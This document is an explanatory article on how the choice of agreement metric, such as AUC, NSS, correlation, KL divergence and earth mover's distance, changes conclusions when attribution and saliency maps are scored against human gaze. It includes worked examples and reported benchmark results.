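# How the choice of agreement metric changes conclusions about model explanations

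## What is compared when an explanation is scored

An attribution map gives each feature of an input a score for how much it mattered to a machine-learning model's output. The features are pixels or small patches in an image, and words or fragments of words (tokens) in a text. Developers, doctors and auditors use attribution maps to check what a model relies on, for instance whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant parts of an X-ray. Different methods can produce conflicting maps for the same model and input, so the maps need checking too. Researchers often do this with an agreement metric, a function that compares a map with a reference, such as a record of where people looked, and returns one number for how well they match.

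There is no standard metric for scoring explanations. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications proposing automatic ways to evaluate explanations, and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. Few of the proposals include a threshold for a good explanation, so a score is mostly useful for comparing one method with another. Two metrics can order the same pair of maps, methods or models in opposite ways. This is called a ranking reversal, and readers cannot see it in a paper that reports only one of the two metrics.

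### How methods produce an attribution map

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. For a husky in the snow that the classifier misclassified as a wolf, the attribution map highlights the snow.

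Ribeiro and colleagues' text example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. For one post, the map gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues made both maps with their method LIME, which hides random subsets of the words or image regions, records the model's output each time, fits a simple linear model to the results, and uses the linear model's weights as the scores.

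A gradient method computes how fast the predicted class's score changes as each pixel changes very slightly. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, where the picture has shrunk to a coarse grid. It weights each of the layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the class score, adds them up, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result back to the size of the image. Occlusion covers one region at a time with a neutral value and records how far the class score falls. Shapley-type methods use a rule from game theory that adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each feature the average change it makes to the class score. There are far too many orders to try them all, so programs sample some of them.

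Explanation methods produce maps that differ in form as well as content. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026), Grad-CAM used a grid of 14 × 14 cells, while a method for another type of network used 28 × 28. Some methods also give negative scores to features that count against the prediction, but Grad-CAM does not. These differences will therefore also affect any metric that is sensitive to blur or empty regions, even where two methods highlight the same part of the image.

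### What a map can be scored against

An explanation map, which ranks input features by importance, can be compared with human data, such as records of where people looked or the regions and words they marked as important. It can also be compared with the model's own behaviour, as in a removal test, which deletes or keeps the features that the map ranks highly and records how the output changes. Other scores compare the map with a second explanation of the same output, or with the map that the same method produces after someone replaces the model's learned weights with random ones. In that last case high agreement is a bad sign, because a map that barely changes cannot reflect what the model learned.

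Researchers have worked on some of these references far more than others. Dembinsky and colleagues counted 119 publications proposing tests against annotated or synthetic data, 75 proposing tests that use the explanation to guide how the input is perturbed, and only 5 proposing tests that randomise the model's parameters.

### Human-likeness and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is scored against people, from faithfulness, which is scored against the model. Plausibility, or human-likeness when the reference is human gaze or annotation, is how well an explanation fits what people find convincing. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses a slightly more practical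 definition, in which a faithful explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input.

A map that highlights the snow in the husky photo would score badly against human gaze, because a person naming the animal would presumably look at the animal. The map is still right, because the snow decided the classifier's answer. Such maps also proved useful when Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing any maps, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing them, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. An evaluator who chose an explanation method by how closely its maps matched human gaze could have rejected the maps that exposed the fault.

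Ribeiro and colleagues built that classifier to be bad, but ordinary image classifiers can use backgrounds too. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that models trained only on backgrounds classified images correctly about 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Human gaze on the main object may therefore be a poor guide to what an image classifier used.

The opposite failure is an explanation that people like but that has little to do with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then justifies another component's decision. Its training does not tie the justification to how that component reached the decision.

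As Dembinsky and colleagues point out, an odd-looking map may mean that the model is relying on the wrong evidence or that the method has misreported a sound model. Someone who sees only the map cannot tell which. Faithfulness tests are meant to separate the two, but nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use stand-ins that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes this problem as still open. Shanklin and colleagues call two faithfulness criteria "rank-non-equivalent" if, for some output of some model, they rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Rankings can therefore reverse even when everyone agrees that faithfulness is the goal.

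### How researchers turn gaze into a map

An eye tracker records where a person is looking many times a second. The eye moves in jumps, and the points where it rests are called fixations. For MIT300, a benchmark of 300 natural photographs, participants looked freely at each picture for two seconds, long enough for about four to six fixations each. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) reports that the data cover 39 observers per image.

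Fixations are isolated points, and two groups of people looking at the same picture will never fixate on exactly the same pixels. Researchers therefore blur each point with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped spread of values, and add the results into one continuous surface, the fixation map. The usual standard deviation is one degree of visual angle, about 35 pixels on MIT300, which roughly matches the area a person sees sharply during a fixation and allows for error in the eye tracker. Bylinskii and colleagues found that the choice of blur can change scores considerably. Some research groups tune the blur on data instead of fixing it at one degree.

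The people and the task also vary. Stefani and colleagues used gaze data from 25 people without bird expertise identifying birds, 20 people freely viewing faces, and one radiologist reading 1,083 chest X-rays. The "human gaze" in the X-ray results is therefore that of a single expert.

The term "saliency map" is confusing because it has two meanings. In research on eye movements, it means a fixation model's prediction of where people will look, which is more clearly called a predicted fixation map. In research on explanations, it means an attribution map. Both are usually shown as a coloured overlay on a photograph, and researchers apply the same metrics to both. But a predicted fixation map is correct when it matches gaze, whereas an attribution map can be correct about its model without matching anyone's gaze.

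### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlation

An explanation map assigns a number to each pixel of an image, so a correlation coefficient can measure how closely two maps of the same image agree. The three common coefficients all range from −1 to 1.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired numbers follow a straight line. It is 1 if they fall exactly on a rising line, near 0 if they have no linear trend, and −1 if they fall exactly on a falling line. Adding a constant to every value in a map, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, does not change the correlation.

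Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of values, so a few very large values no longer dominate. Kendall correlation also depends only on order, but it is computed from pairs of items. The number of pairs ordered oppositely in the two lists is subtracted from the number ordered the same way, and the result is divided by the total number of pairs (ties need a small correction).

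The same coefficients can also compare rankings of methods or models instead of pixels. They then measure how far two metrics agree about which method or model is better. A paper may use Spearman correlation for both purposes, but the two values mean different things.

### From one image to a published claim

Stefani and colleagues compared attribution maps for chest X-rays with the radiologist's fixation maps. They stretched each attribution map to the size of the image, set negative scores to zero, and rescaled the attribution map and the fixation map so that the values in each added up to one. They then used an agreement metric to score each image and averaged the scores over 107 test images, which gave one figure for each of six combinations of classifier and attribution method. Ranking the combinations by these averages supports a conclusion about which one is most human-like.

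The table gives averages for two of their metrics. Jensen–Shannon similarity compares the two maps as distributions and equals 1 when they are identical. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM are variants of Grad-CAM, while ViTLRP and MambaLRP pass the class score backwards through the network and divide it among the inputs.

| Classifier and attribution method | Jensen–Shannon similarity | Rank | Pearson correlation | Rank |
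|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Mamba, MambaLRP | 0.82 | 1 | −0.01 | 5 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.74 | 2 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Vision transformer (frozen), ViTLRP | 0.65 | 3 | −0.04 | 6 |
| ResNet-50, Ablation-CAM | 0.64 | 4 | 0.21 | 2 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 5 | 0.15 | 4 |
| Vision transformer, ViTLRP | 0.48 | 6 | 0.16 | 3 |

The two rankings put 7 of the 15 pairs in the same order and 8 in opposite orders, which gives a Kendall correlation of −0.07. The Spearman correlation is −0.14, so knowing one ranking barely helps in guessing the other. Stefani and colleagues also report a very strong Spearman correlation among their metrics, but they computed it on the scores of individual images. Metrics can give similar rankings of how well individual images match gaze and still rank the methods differently.

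Stefani and colleagues' conclusion that freezing improves interpretability in medical imaging depends directly on this choice. "Frozen" in the table means that training on the X-rays left most of the network's earlier weights unchanged. With freezing, Jensen–Shannon similarity rises from 0.48 to 0.65, but Pearson correlation for the same maps falls from 0.16 to −0.04.

The top row is also hard to interpret. Stefani and colleagues take it to mean that the map covers the right region but gets the intensities wrong. However, a nearly flat map could produce a similar pair of numbers if the radiologist's gaze was widely spread. A chance baseline, the score of a map that ignores the input, would help distinguish these explanations, but the results don't include one.

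A change of metric can also reorder the methods below the winner, with or without changing the winner. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, asked four vision-language models to list the points where people would look in 33 scenes. They turned the answers into predicted fixation maps, which they compared with the gaze of ten people. Gemini Pro came first on Pearson correlation and on NSS and AUC, two metrics that score a map at the fixated places. It came last on KL divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. GPT-4o came first on that metric. Second place went to GPT-4o on Pearson correlation (0.515, against 0.514 for Gemini Flash) and to Gemini Flash on NSS (1.01, against 0.99 for GPT-4o). With only 33 images, those margins are too small to rank the two models reliably.

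Whether a map beats chance can also depend on the metric. Bylinskii and colleagues scored a deliberately wrong prediction, the fixation map of a different, randomly chosen image. It beat a uniform map on Pearson correlation (0.20 against 0), NSS (0.49 against 0) and AUC (0.68 against 0.50). It did far worse than the uniform map on KL divergence (6.12 against 2.09, where lower is better), because that metric adds a very large penalty wherever people looked and the map is close to zero.

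The remaining comparison is with the human ceiling, the score obtained when one person's or group's fixations are used to predict another's. Fixations gather near the middle of a picture whatever it shows, a tendency known as centre bias, so a plain central blob predicts some of them. In Bylinskii and colleagues' results, such a blob scores 0.78 on AUC, which is 85% of the estimated ceiling of 0.92 for an unlimited number of observers. On NSS it scores 0.92, which is 28% of the ceiling of 3.29. Part of this gap arises because chance is 0.5 on AUC and 0 on NSS, but the blob still reaches 67% of the AUC ceiling after chance is subtracted from both the score and the ceiling.

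*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports agreement with human fixations as a percentage of the human upper bound. It also reports a centre baseline, made by averaging people's fixation maps over the other 199 images. A stricter check uses a Spearman correlation that discounts whatever the centre baseline already explains, with the upper bound recalculated to match. The four models trained for the paper remained aligned with human gaze under this check.

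## How the eight fixation metrics are calculated

Studies that compare a map with human fixations mostly choose from eight agreement metrics: AUC, shuffled AUC (sAUC), normalised scanpath saliency (NSS), Pearson correlation (CC), similarity (SIM), Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), information gain (IG) and earth mover's distance (EMD). According to Bylinskii and colleagues, researchers invented sAUC, NSS and IG for eye-tracking data and adapted the other five from signal detection, statistics, image matching and information theory.

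The metrics are still in regular use. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Video Saliency Prediction* (2026) describes a competition for models that predict where people look in videos. The competition ranked teams by their average rank on CC, SIM, AUC and NSS. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) applies the same four metrics and KL to attention maps from vision transformers.

### An example with five cells

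The example image has five cells in a row, where people's fixations fall with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Map A gives the cells the values 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0 and 0. Map B gives them 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. A is too concentrated, because it gives 0 to three cells that together receive a fifth of fixations. B is too flat, but it never gives a less-fixated cell a higher value than a more-fixated one. The table also includes a uniform map, with 0.2 in every cell.

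| Metric | Map A | Map B | Uniform map | Better of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.50 | B |
| sAUC | 0.785 | 0.778 | 0.50 | A |
| NSS | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0 | A |
| CC | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0 | A |
| SIM | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | A |
| KL, in nats (lower is better) | infinite | 0.15 | 0.37 | B |
| Information gain, in bits | minus infinity | 0.32 | 0 | B |
| EMD, in cells (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1.15 | A |

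AUC, sAUC, NSS and information gain normally use individual fixations. The scores here are the expected averages over many fixations drawn from the human distribution. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2018) analyses the metrics in the same way. For sAUC, fixations on other images are assumed to fall on the five cells with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Information gain uses the uniform map as its baseline.

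### Fixation points and blurred fixation maps

AUC, sAUC, NSS and information gain use the saliency map's values at the recorded fixation points. CC, SIM, KL and EMD compare the saliency map with a fixation map, which is made by blurring those points, so someone must first choose how much to blur them. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (Jia and Bruce, 2020) searched for the blur that best reproduced the fixation maps of four datasets and found standard deviations of 19, 20, 24 and 41 pixels, on images of different sizes.

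Kümmerer, Bylinskii and colleagues report in *MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark* that they re-evaluated every model on the CAT2000 dataset in July 2023. The blur they had used did not match the one supplied with the dataset, and correcting it changed the CC, KL and SIM scores. Information gain also changed, because they had subtracted the wrong baseline score.

Fixation maps also need more data. Wilming, Betz and colleagues (2011), in *Measures and Limits of Models of Fixation Selection*, note that KL and correlation need many fixations to estimate the human distribution well, while AUC and NSS can work with very few and have no settings to choose.

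Some programs don't follow this division. They apply a threshold to a fixation map and count the pixels above it as fixated, so AUC and NSS also depend on the threshold chosen. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* calculates NSS at "pseudo-fixated pixels" in the most-fixated regions. Programs also differ in how they count repeated fixations. The original MIT benchmark counted several fixations on the same pixel as one, but its successor, the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark, counts each one.

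### Rescaling and invariance

Programs usually rescale a map before scoring it, and the kind of rescaling determines which changes to the map don't affect its score. For NSS and CC, they subtract the map's mean from every value and divide by its standard deviation. For SIM, KL, information gain and EMD, they divide every value by the map's total, so the values add up to one. AUC and sAUC depend only on the order of the values. The scores for a uniform map in the next table are Bylinskii and colleagues' averages over the MIT300 photographs.

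| Metric | Human data | Range | Uniform map | Changes that leave the score the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | points | 0 to 1 | 0.50 | any change that preserves order |
| sAUC | points, plus points from other images | 0 to 1 | 0.50 | any change that preserves order |
| NSS | points | no limits | 0 | adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number |
| CC | blurred map | −1 to 1 | 0 | adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number |
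| SIM | blurred map | 0 to 1 | 0.33 | multiplying by a positive number |
| KL | blurred map | 0 (best) upwards | 2.09 | multiplying by a positive number |
| Information gain | points, plus a baseline map | no limits | −1.24 | multiplying by a positive number |
| EMD | blurred map | 0 (best) upwards | 6.35 | multiplying by a positive number |

A uniform map scores zero on NSS and CC by convention, because its standard deviation is zero and both formulas would divide by it.

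SIM, KL, information gain and EMD treat an attribution map as a distribution, which cannot contain negative values, so negative scores have to be removed first. Stefani and colleagues set them to zero for their X-ray comparison. Kümmerer and colleagues' program instead subtracts the lowest value from every pixel. For the scores 3, 1, 0 and −1, scaled afterward to sum to 1, the first method gives 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, while the second gives 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 and 0. Subtracting the lowest value does not change AUC, NSS or CC, but setting negative scores to zero can change all eight metrics.

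### AUC

AUC treats the map as a way of sorting pixels into fixated and unfixated. For a given threshold, the true positive rate is the share of fixations on pixels above the threshold. The false positive rate is the share of comparison pixels, called negatives, above the same threshold. Each threshold gives one point on a graph, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. AUC is the area beneath the curve that joins these points.

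Kümmerer and colleagues prove that this area has a simpler meaning. Pick one fixation and one negative at random, and guess that the pixel with the higher value is the fixated one, tossing a coin if they are equal. AUC is the probability of guessing correctly:

AUC = Pr(value at fixation > value at negative) + ½ Pr(the two values are equal)

In the five-cell example, every cell is equally likely to be the negative. In map A, the first cell scores higher than the other four and ties with itself, so a fixation on it gives 4.5/5 = 0.9. A fixation on the second cell gives 0.7. The three empty cells tie with one another, so a fixation on any of them gives 0.3. The total is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.72.

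In map B, the last three cells give 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the total is 0.73. B scores higher than A because it ranks the third cell above the fourth and fifth, which each receive half as many fixations, while A ties all three. B's flatness doesn't lower its score, and 0.73 is the highest score possible here, since the human distribution scores no higher. The maximum is also below 1 in real data because, as Wilming and colleagues explain, any pixel can be fixated, so the fixated and unfixated sets overlap.

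False alarms with low values barely lower AUC, even when they cover the background, because most fixated pixels have higher values. A miss lowers AUC more, but only by a limited amount, because a fixation on the lowest pixel in the map can at worst rank below every pixel it is compared with. The distance between a false alarm and the nearest fixation doesn't affect AUC.

AUC's invariance depends on distinct values staying distinct. An 8-bit image file can store only 256 levels, so many low values become equal. Kümmerer and colleagues measured this effect for DeepGaze II, a fixation model that puts very low values on large parts of an image. Its AUC fell by 0.004 when they stored its map directly, but by 0.00004 when they first spread the values evenly over the available levels.

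How ties are treated can matter much more than that. Jia and Bruce reduced a map to three levels and obtained an AUC of 0.573. Adding a little random noise to break the ties raised it to 0.774, and using a smooth Gaussian map instead of noise raised it to 0.790. The original MIT program added noise, but the current one handles ties directly, so a constant map scores exactly 0.5.

### How the AUC variants choose their negatives

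AUC-Judd uses every pixel without a fixation as a negative. AUC-Borji draws as many random pixels as there are fixations, repeats this 100 times and averages the results. Both estimate the same quantity, but the original AUC-Borji program tests thresholds only in steps of 0.1, which can distort the score of a map whose values are close together. The current benchmark uses all pixels as negatives, including the fixated ones, as the five-cell example does.

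Shuffled AUC takes its negatives from places where people looked in other images. These places are mostly near the middle, so a central blob captures as many negatives as fixations and scores about 0.5. The original program took fixations from 10 other images and averaged over 100 random draws, while the current one uses all fixations from all other images.

This change of negatives alone reverses the order of maps A and B. Kümmerer and colleagues show that a map gets the best sAUC when it ranks pixels by the probability of a fixation on this image divided by the probability on other images. For the five cells, those ratios are 5, 1.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The last cell should therefore rank above the third and fourth, but B ranks it last. A ties all three, which is a smaller mistake.

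Correcting for centre bias creates other problems. Jia and Bruce point out that sAUC can favour maps that emphasise the edges of the image. It also gives no credit for correctly predicting that people will look at the centre. *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) notes that, of two neighbouring pixels on the same object, one can be counted as a fixation and the other as a negative. Jia and Bruce propose farthest-neighbour AUC, which takes negatives from the images whose fixations are laid out most differently from those on the image being scored.

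Papers use the names of the AUC variants inconsistently. *Saliency and Human Fixations* (Riche, Duvinage and colleagues) uses "AUC-Borji" for shuffled AUC. It describes AUC-Judd as using a random sample of pixels as negatives, which matches what Bylinskii and colleagues call AUC-Borji. *Metrics for Saliency Models Validation* (Mancas and Riche, 2025) also credits the random-sample version to Judd, but calls it "hAUC". A paper therefore needs to describe its negatives as well as name the variant.

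### NSS and Pearson correlation

NSS is the average height of the map at the fixations, in standard deviations above the map's mean. With N fixations, a map P, its mean μ and its standard deviation σ, the formula is:

NSS = (1/N) × Σ (P(x) − μ) / σ, summed over the fixated points x

An NSS of 1 means the map is on average one standard deviation above its mean where people looked. A negative score means people tended to look where the map was below its mean.

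Map A has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.276, so its standardised values are 1.81, 0.36, −0.73, −0.73 and −0.73. Weighting them by the human probabilities gives 0.87. Map B has a standard deviation of 0.071 and standardised values of 1.41, 0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41, and the same weighting gives 0.81.

Standardisation removes B's low contrast and leaves only its shape. B falls in equal steps from left to right, whereas human fixations have a tall peak and a nearly flat tail. A has a similar peak and tail, so it scores higher. A's empty cells are only somewhat below average, and NSS handles zero like any other value.

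CC is the Pearson correlation between the map and the fixation map Q, so it standardises both:

CC = cov(P, Q) / (σ of P × σ of Q)

Here cov is the covariance, the average product of the two maps' deviations from their means. If the fixations used for NSS come from the distribution that CC uses as its reference, the expected NSS is CC multiplied by a number that depends only on the human data. In the five-cell example this number is 0.88 for every map, so the two metrics rank maps in the same order. In practice the rankings can differ a little, because CC uses blurred fixations and NSS uses the original points.

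This affects benchmarks that average ranks. On the four metrics in the NTIRE challenge, map A would have an average rank of 1.25 and map B 1.75, because A comes first on three of the four. But two of those three are nearly the same measurement.

CC treats misses and false alarms symmetrically, so exchanging the two maps leaves the score unchanged. Bylinskii and colleagues find that NSS behaves similarly. A few false alarms have little effect on it, but many raise the map's mean and change its standard deviation, which lowers the standardised values at the fixations. Neither metric accounts for spatial distance, although the blur in the fixation map gives CC some tolerance for near misses.

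Extreme values can also distort NSS. One very large value on a fixated pixel can raise the score considerably, and a map that is high almost everywhere except at the fixations can score far below zero.

### Similarity

SIM measures how much two distributions overlap. After dividing each map by its total, the program takes the smaller of the two values at every pixel and adds them up:

SIM = Σ min(Pᵢ, Qᵢ), summed over all pixels i

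SIM is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no overlap. Kümmerer and colleagues show that it equals 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the maps, so 1 − SIM is the share of the map's weight that is in the wrong place.

Map A overlaps the human distribution by 0.5 in the first cell and 0.3 in the second, for a total SIM of 0.80. The other 20% of its weight is excess in the first cell. Map B has 25% of its weight in the wrong place and scores 0.75. Each cell that A leaves empty lowers its score only by the human probability there, which is at most 0.1. The uniform map scores 0.60, so a high SIM on its own may mean little.

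Bylinskii and colleagues describe SIM as more sensitive to misses than to false alarms. But the formula itself is symmetric, because once both maps sum to one, the total excess in some pixels equals the total shortfall in others. Any asymmetry must therefore come from how the errors change the map before it is rescaled. The distance between predicted and human fixations has no effect on SIM beyond the tolerance that blurring provides. SIM is also sensitive to whether the map has the same blur as the human reference.

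One step in the original MIT program could also change which map scores higher. The program rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 before dividing by the total, which forces at least one pixel to zero. This turns B into 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and raises its SIM to 0.85, above A's 0.80. If the program also rescales the human map, A scores higher again, by 0.90 to 0.77. The current benchmark has dropped this step because there is no reason a pixel should have a probability of zero.

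### KL divergence and the regularising constant

KL measures how much information is lost when the map stands in for the human distribution:

KL = Σ Qᵢ × ln(Qᵢ / Pᵢ), summed over all pixels i

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Each pixel's contribution depends on the ratio of the two values, weighted by how often people looked there. The penalty is moderate if the map is half as high as it should be at a pixel, but the score is infinite if the map is zero where people looked, because the ratio is then infinite.

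Map B is positive everywhere, and its KL is 0.15. Map A has zeros in three cells that people looked at, so its KL is infinite, however well its other two values fit. As a probability, a zero means that a fixation there is impossible, which a single fixation disproves. But in an attribution map, a zero may only mean that the region is unimportant. Bylinskii and colleagues warn that dividing such a map by its total does not make it a genuine probability prediction.

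Programs avoid infinite scores by adding a small regularising constant, ε. In the MIT benchmark's version, each term is:

Qᵢ × ln(ε + Qᵢ / (ε + Pᵢ))

The benchmark's ε is 2.2204 × 10⁻¹⁶, a standard value built into the programming language MATLAB. For map A, the five terms are then −0.17, 0, 3.37, 1.65 and 1.65, which add up to about 6.5. Almost the whole score comes from the three empty cells. With ε = 0.01, the score is about 0.22. Each tenfold decrease in ε raises A's score by roughly 0.46, even though the map and the fixations stay the same.

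The value of ε can also change which map scores better. With ε = 0.01, B still leads, by 0.12 to 0.22. With ε = 0.02, A leads, by 0.07 to 0.09. Both values of ε are large for real images. The average value in a map with a million pixels is one millionth, so adding 0.01 to every pixel would swamp the original values. The right size for ε therefore depends on the number of pixels.

Changing the map itself can have the same effect. Adding 0.1 to every cell of A and dividing by the new total lowers its KL from infinity to 0.015, a tenth of B's score, but leaves AUC, NSS and CC unchanged. The KL score of a map with many zeros may therefore depend more on how the map was prepared than on where its peaks are.

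Papers do not all use the same formula. *Learning Human Visual Attention on 3D Surfaces through Geometry-Queried Semantic Priors* (2026) adds ε only to the denominator, which would give map A 0.21 instead of 0.22 at ε = 0.01. Swapping P and Q makes a bigger difference. A's KL falls to a finite 0.24, because each term is now weighted by the map's own value, so its empty cells add nothing. In this direction, KL mainly penalises false alarms. Some researchers add the KL values from both directions to get a symmetric score.

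Bylinskii and colleagues also describe an older metric with the same name. It makes one histogram of the map's values at fixated places and another of its values at unfixated places, then calculates the divergence between them. KL scores from the two metrics are not comparable.

### Information gain

Information gain measures how much better a map predicts the fixations than a baseline map C does:

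IG = (1/N) × Σ [log₂ P(x) − log₂ C(x)], summed over the fixated points x

The baseline is usually a centre-bias map that is the same for every image, as in *DeepGaze IIE* (2021). A score of zero then means that the evaluated map predicts the fixations no better than centre bias. The unit is bits per fixation. *Deep Gaze I* (2014) explains that using a model with a gain of one bit to encode the data saves one bit per fixation on average. Such a model gives the fixated places twice the baseline's probability, as a geometric average.

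Map B gains 0.32 bits over the uniform baseline. The human distribution would gain 0.54 bits, so B achieves 59% of the possible gain. *Deep Gaze I* reports the same kind of percentage, with 56% for its own fixation model and 34% for the best earlier model.

Map A's gain is minus infinity, or −8.86 bits with the MIT constant added to both maps. That is far below the uniform map's zero, even though A correctly picks out the two most-fixated cells. As with KL, the score depends on every value in the rescaled map, misses can lower it by any amount, and distance has no effect. False alarms lower the score only indirectly, by taking probability away from the places where people looked.

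Information gain resembles KL because, apart from the units, it is approximately the baseline's KL minus the map's KL. On MIT300, the centre-bias baseline has a KL of 1.24 nats and the uniform map has a KL of 2.09. The difference is −0.85 nats, or −1.23 bits, which is close to the uniform map's measured information gain of −1.24 bits.

*How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) argues for information gain, a measure it derives from information theory because comparing the existing metrics with one another could not show which was right. The argument applies to models that predict probabilities. It is weaker for maps that were never meant as probabilities, because someone must first decide how to convert them.

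### Earth mover's distance

EMD is the only one of the eight metrics that grows with the distance between a prediction and the fixations. It treats the map as piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to rearrange them into the human distribution. The cost is the amount moved multiplied by how far it travels:

EMD = the smallest possible Σ fᵢⱼ × dᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of pixels i and j

Here fᵢⱼ is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. The full formula also penalizes differences between the maps' totals, but this penalty is zero when both maps sum to one.

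Map A has 0.2 too much weight in the first cell. Moving 0.1 of it two cells to the right, 0.05 three cells and 0.05 four cells gives a total of 0.55 (weight times distance). In Map B, 0.25 has to move from the last three cells to the first two, for a total of 0.65. Map A does better because less weight has to move. Its zeros bring no special penalty, since nearby weight can fill them without moving far.

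A simpler case shows how EMD differs from the other metrics. Suppose everyone looks at the first cell, one map puts all its weight on the second cell, and another puts all its weight on the fifth. Both maps get the same score on AUC, NSS, CC, SIM, KL and information gain over a uniform baseline. EMD is 1 for the map weighted on the second cell and 4 for the map weighted on the fifth. The sAUC scores can also differ, but only if people look at the second and fifth cells at different rates in other images.

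The penalty for a miss or a false alarm therefore depends on how far away the matching weight is. The calculation is slow because it involves all the pixels together, so Bylinskii and colleagues first shrink both maps to 1/32 of their size, which removes most detail finer than about 32 pixels.

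## Why fixation metrics disagree and how one ranking was recovered

Two fixation metrics may rank two maps differently because they reward different qualities, or because one map has a technical fault, such as zeros in its background, that only one metric penalises heavily. The map's maker can repair such a fault, and the metrics may then agree. Research on fixation models found that these faults cause much of the disagreement, and that most of it disappears when each metric scores a map made to suit it.

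### One observer against a centred blob

Bylinskii and colleagues used one observer's fixation map to predict where the other 38 people looked in each MIT300 photograph, and averaged the scores over all observers. They compared these averages with the centred blob's scores.

| Metric | One observer | Centred blob | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.53 | 0.38 | observer |
| NSS | 1.65 | 0.92 | observer |
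| AUC | 0.80 | 0.78 | observer |
| sAUC | 0.64 | 0.51 | observer |
| EMD (lower is better) | 3.48 | 3.72 | observer |
| SIM | 0.38 | 0.45 | blob |
| KL (lower is better) | 6.19 | 1.24 | blob |
| Information gain, in bits | −8.49 | 0 | blob |

One person fixates only a few places, so their map has a few small peaks with almost nothing between them. The peaks tend to fall on things that attract other people too, which explains the good scores on CC and NSS. But the other 38 people also look at places this person missed, and KL and information gain penalise near-zero values there very heavily. The blob has no detail, but it is positive everywhere and covers more of the area where people look.

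On KL, a single observer does worse than a uniform map, which scores 2.09. A uniform map could therefore beat a human ceiling based on one person's KL score. Bylinskii and colleagues note that a different amount of blur, or some regularisation, might improve the observer's scores, but neither would add information about where people look.

### Deleting parts of a perfect map

Bylinskii and colleagues also damaged the human fixation maps by setting randomly chosen pixels above each map's mean to zero, then scored the damaged maps against the original fixations. To compare the metrics, they expressed each drop in score as a percentage of the difference between the human ceiling and a uniform map's score.

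| Metric | 25% of salient pixels deleted | 50% deleted | 75% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMD | 2% | 3% | 17% |
| CC | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| AUC | 17% | 36% | 60% |
| NSS | 19% | 34% | 52% |
| SIM | 33% | 61% | 82% |
| Information gain | 114% | 237% | 352% |
| KL | 122% | 270% | 391% |

A loss above 100% means the damaged map scores worse than a uniform one. A map missing only a quarter of its salient pixels does this on KL and information gain, though it still has a CC of 0.85. EMD hardly changes, because nearby weight can fill the holes.

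The experiment covers only misses, so it does not show how the metrics compare on false alarms. It is still relevant to attribution maps, because methods such as Grad-CAM can leave parts of an image empty.

### Which metrics rank models alike

Bylinskii and colleagues then ranked the models on the MIT300 benchmark by each metric and calculated the Spearman correlation between every pair of rankings. Among NSS, CC, AUC, EMD and SIM, the correlations range from 0.76 to 0.98. CC and NSS agree most closely, as expected from their formulas. KL and information gain agree with each other but much less with the rest, and shuffled AUC has low correlations with all the others.

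Even within the group of five, some models could switch places. A Spearman correlation of 0.76 typically means that about 20% of model pairs change order.

EMD's place in this group is surprising because it is the only metric that takes distance into account. Bylinskii and colleagues suggest that it belongs there because it favours central predictions, as several of the other metrics do, and because the models of the time mostly missed the right object instead of placing a peak slightly to one side. They expected the second reason to matter less as models improved.

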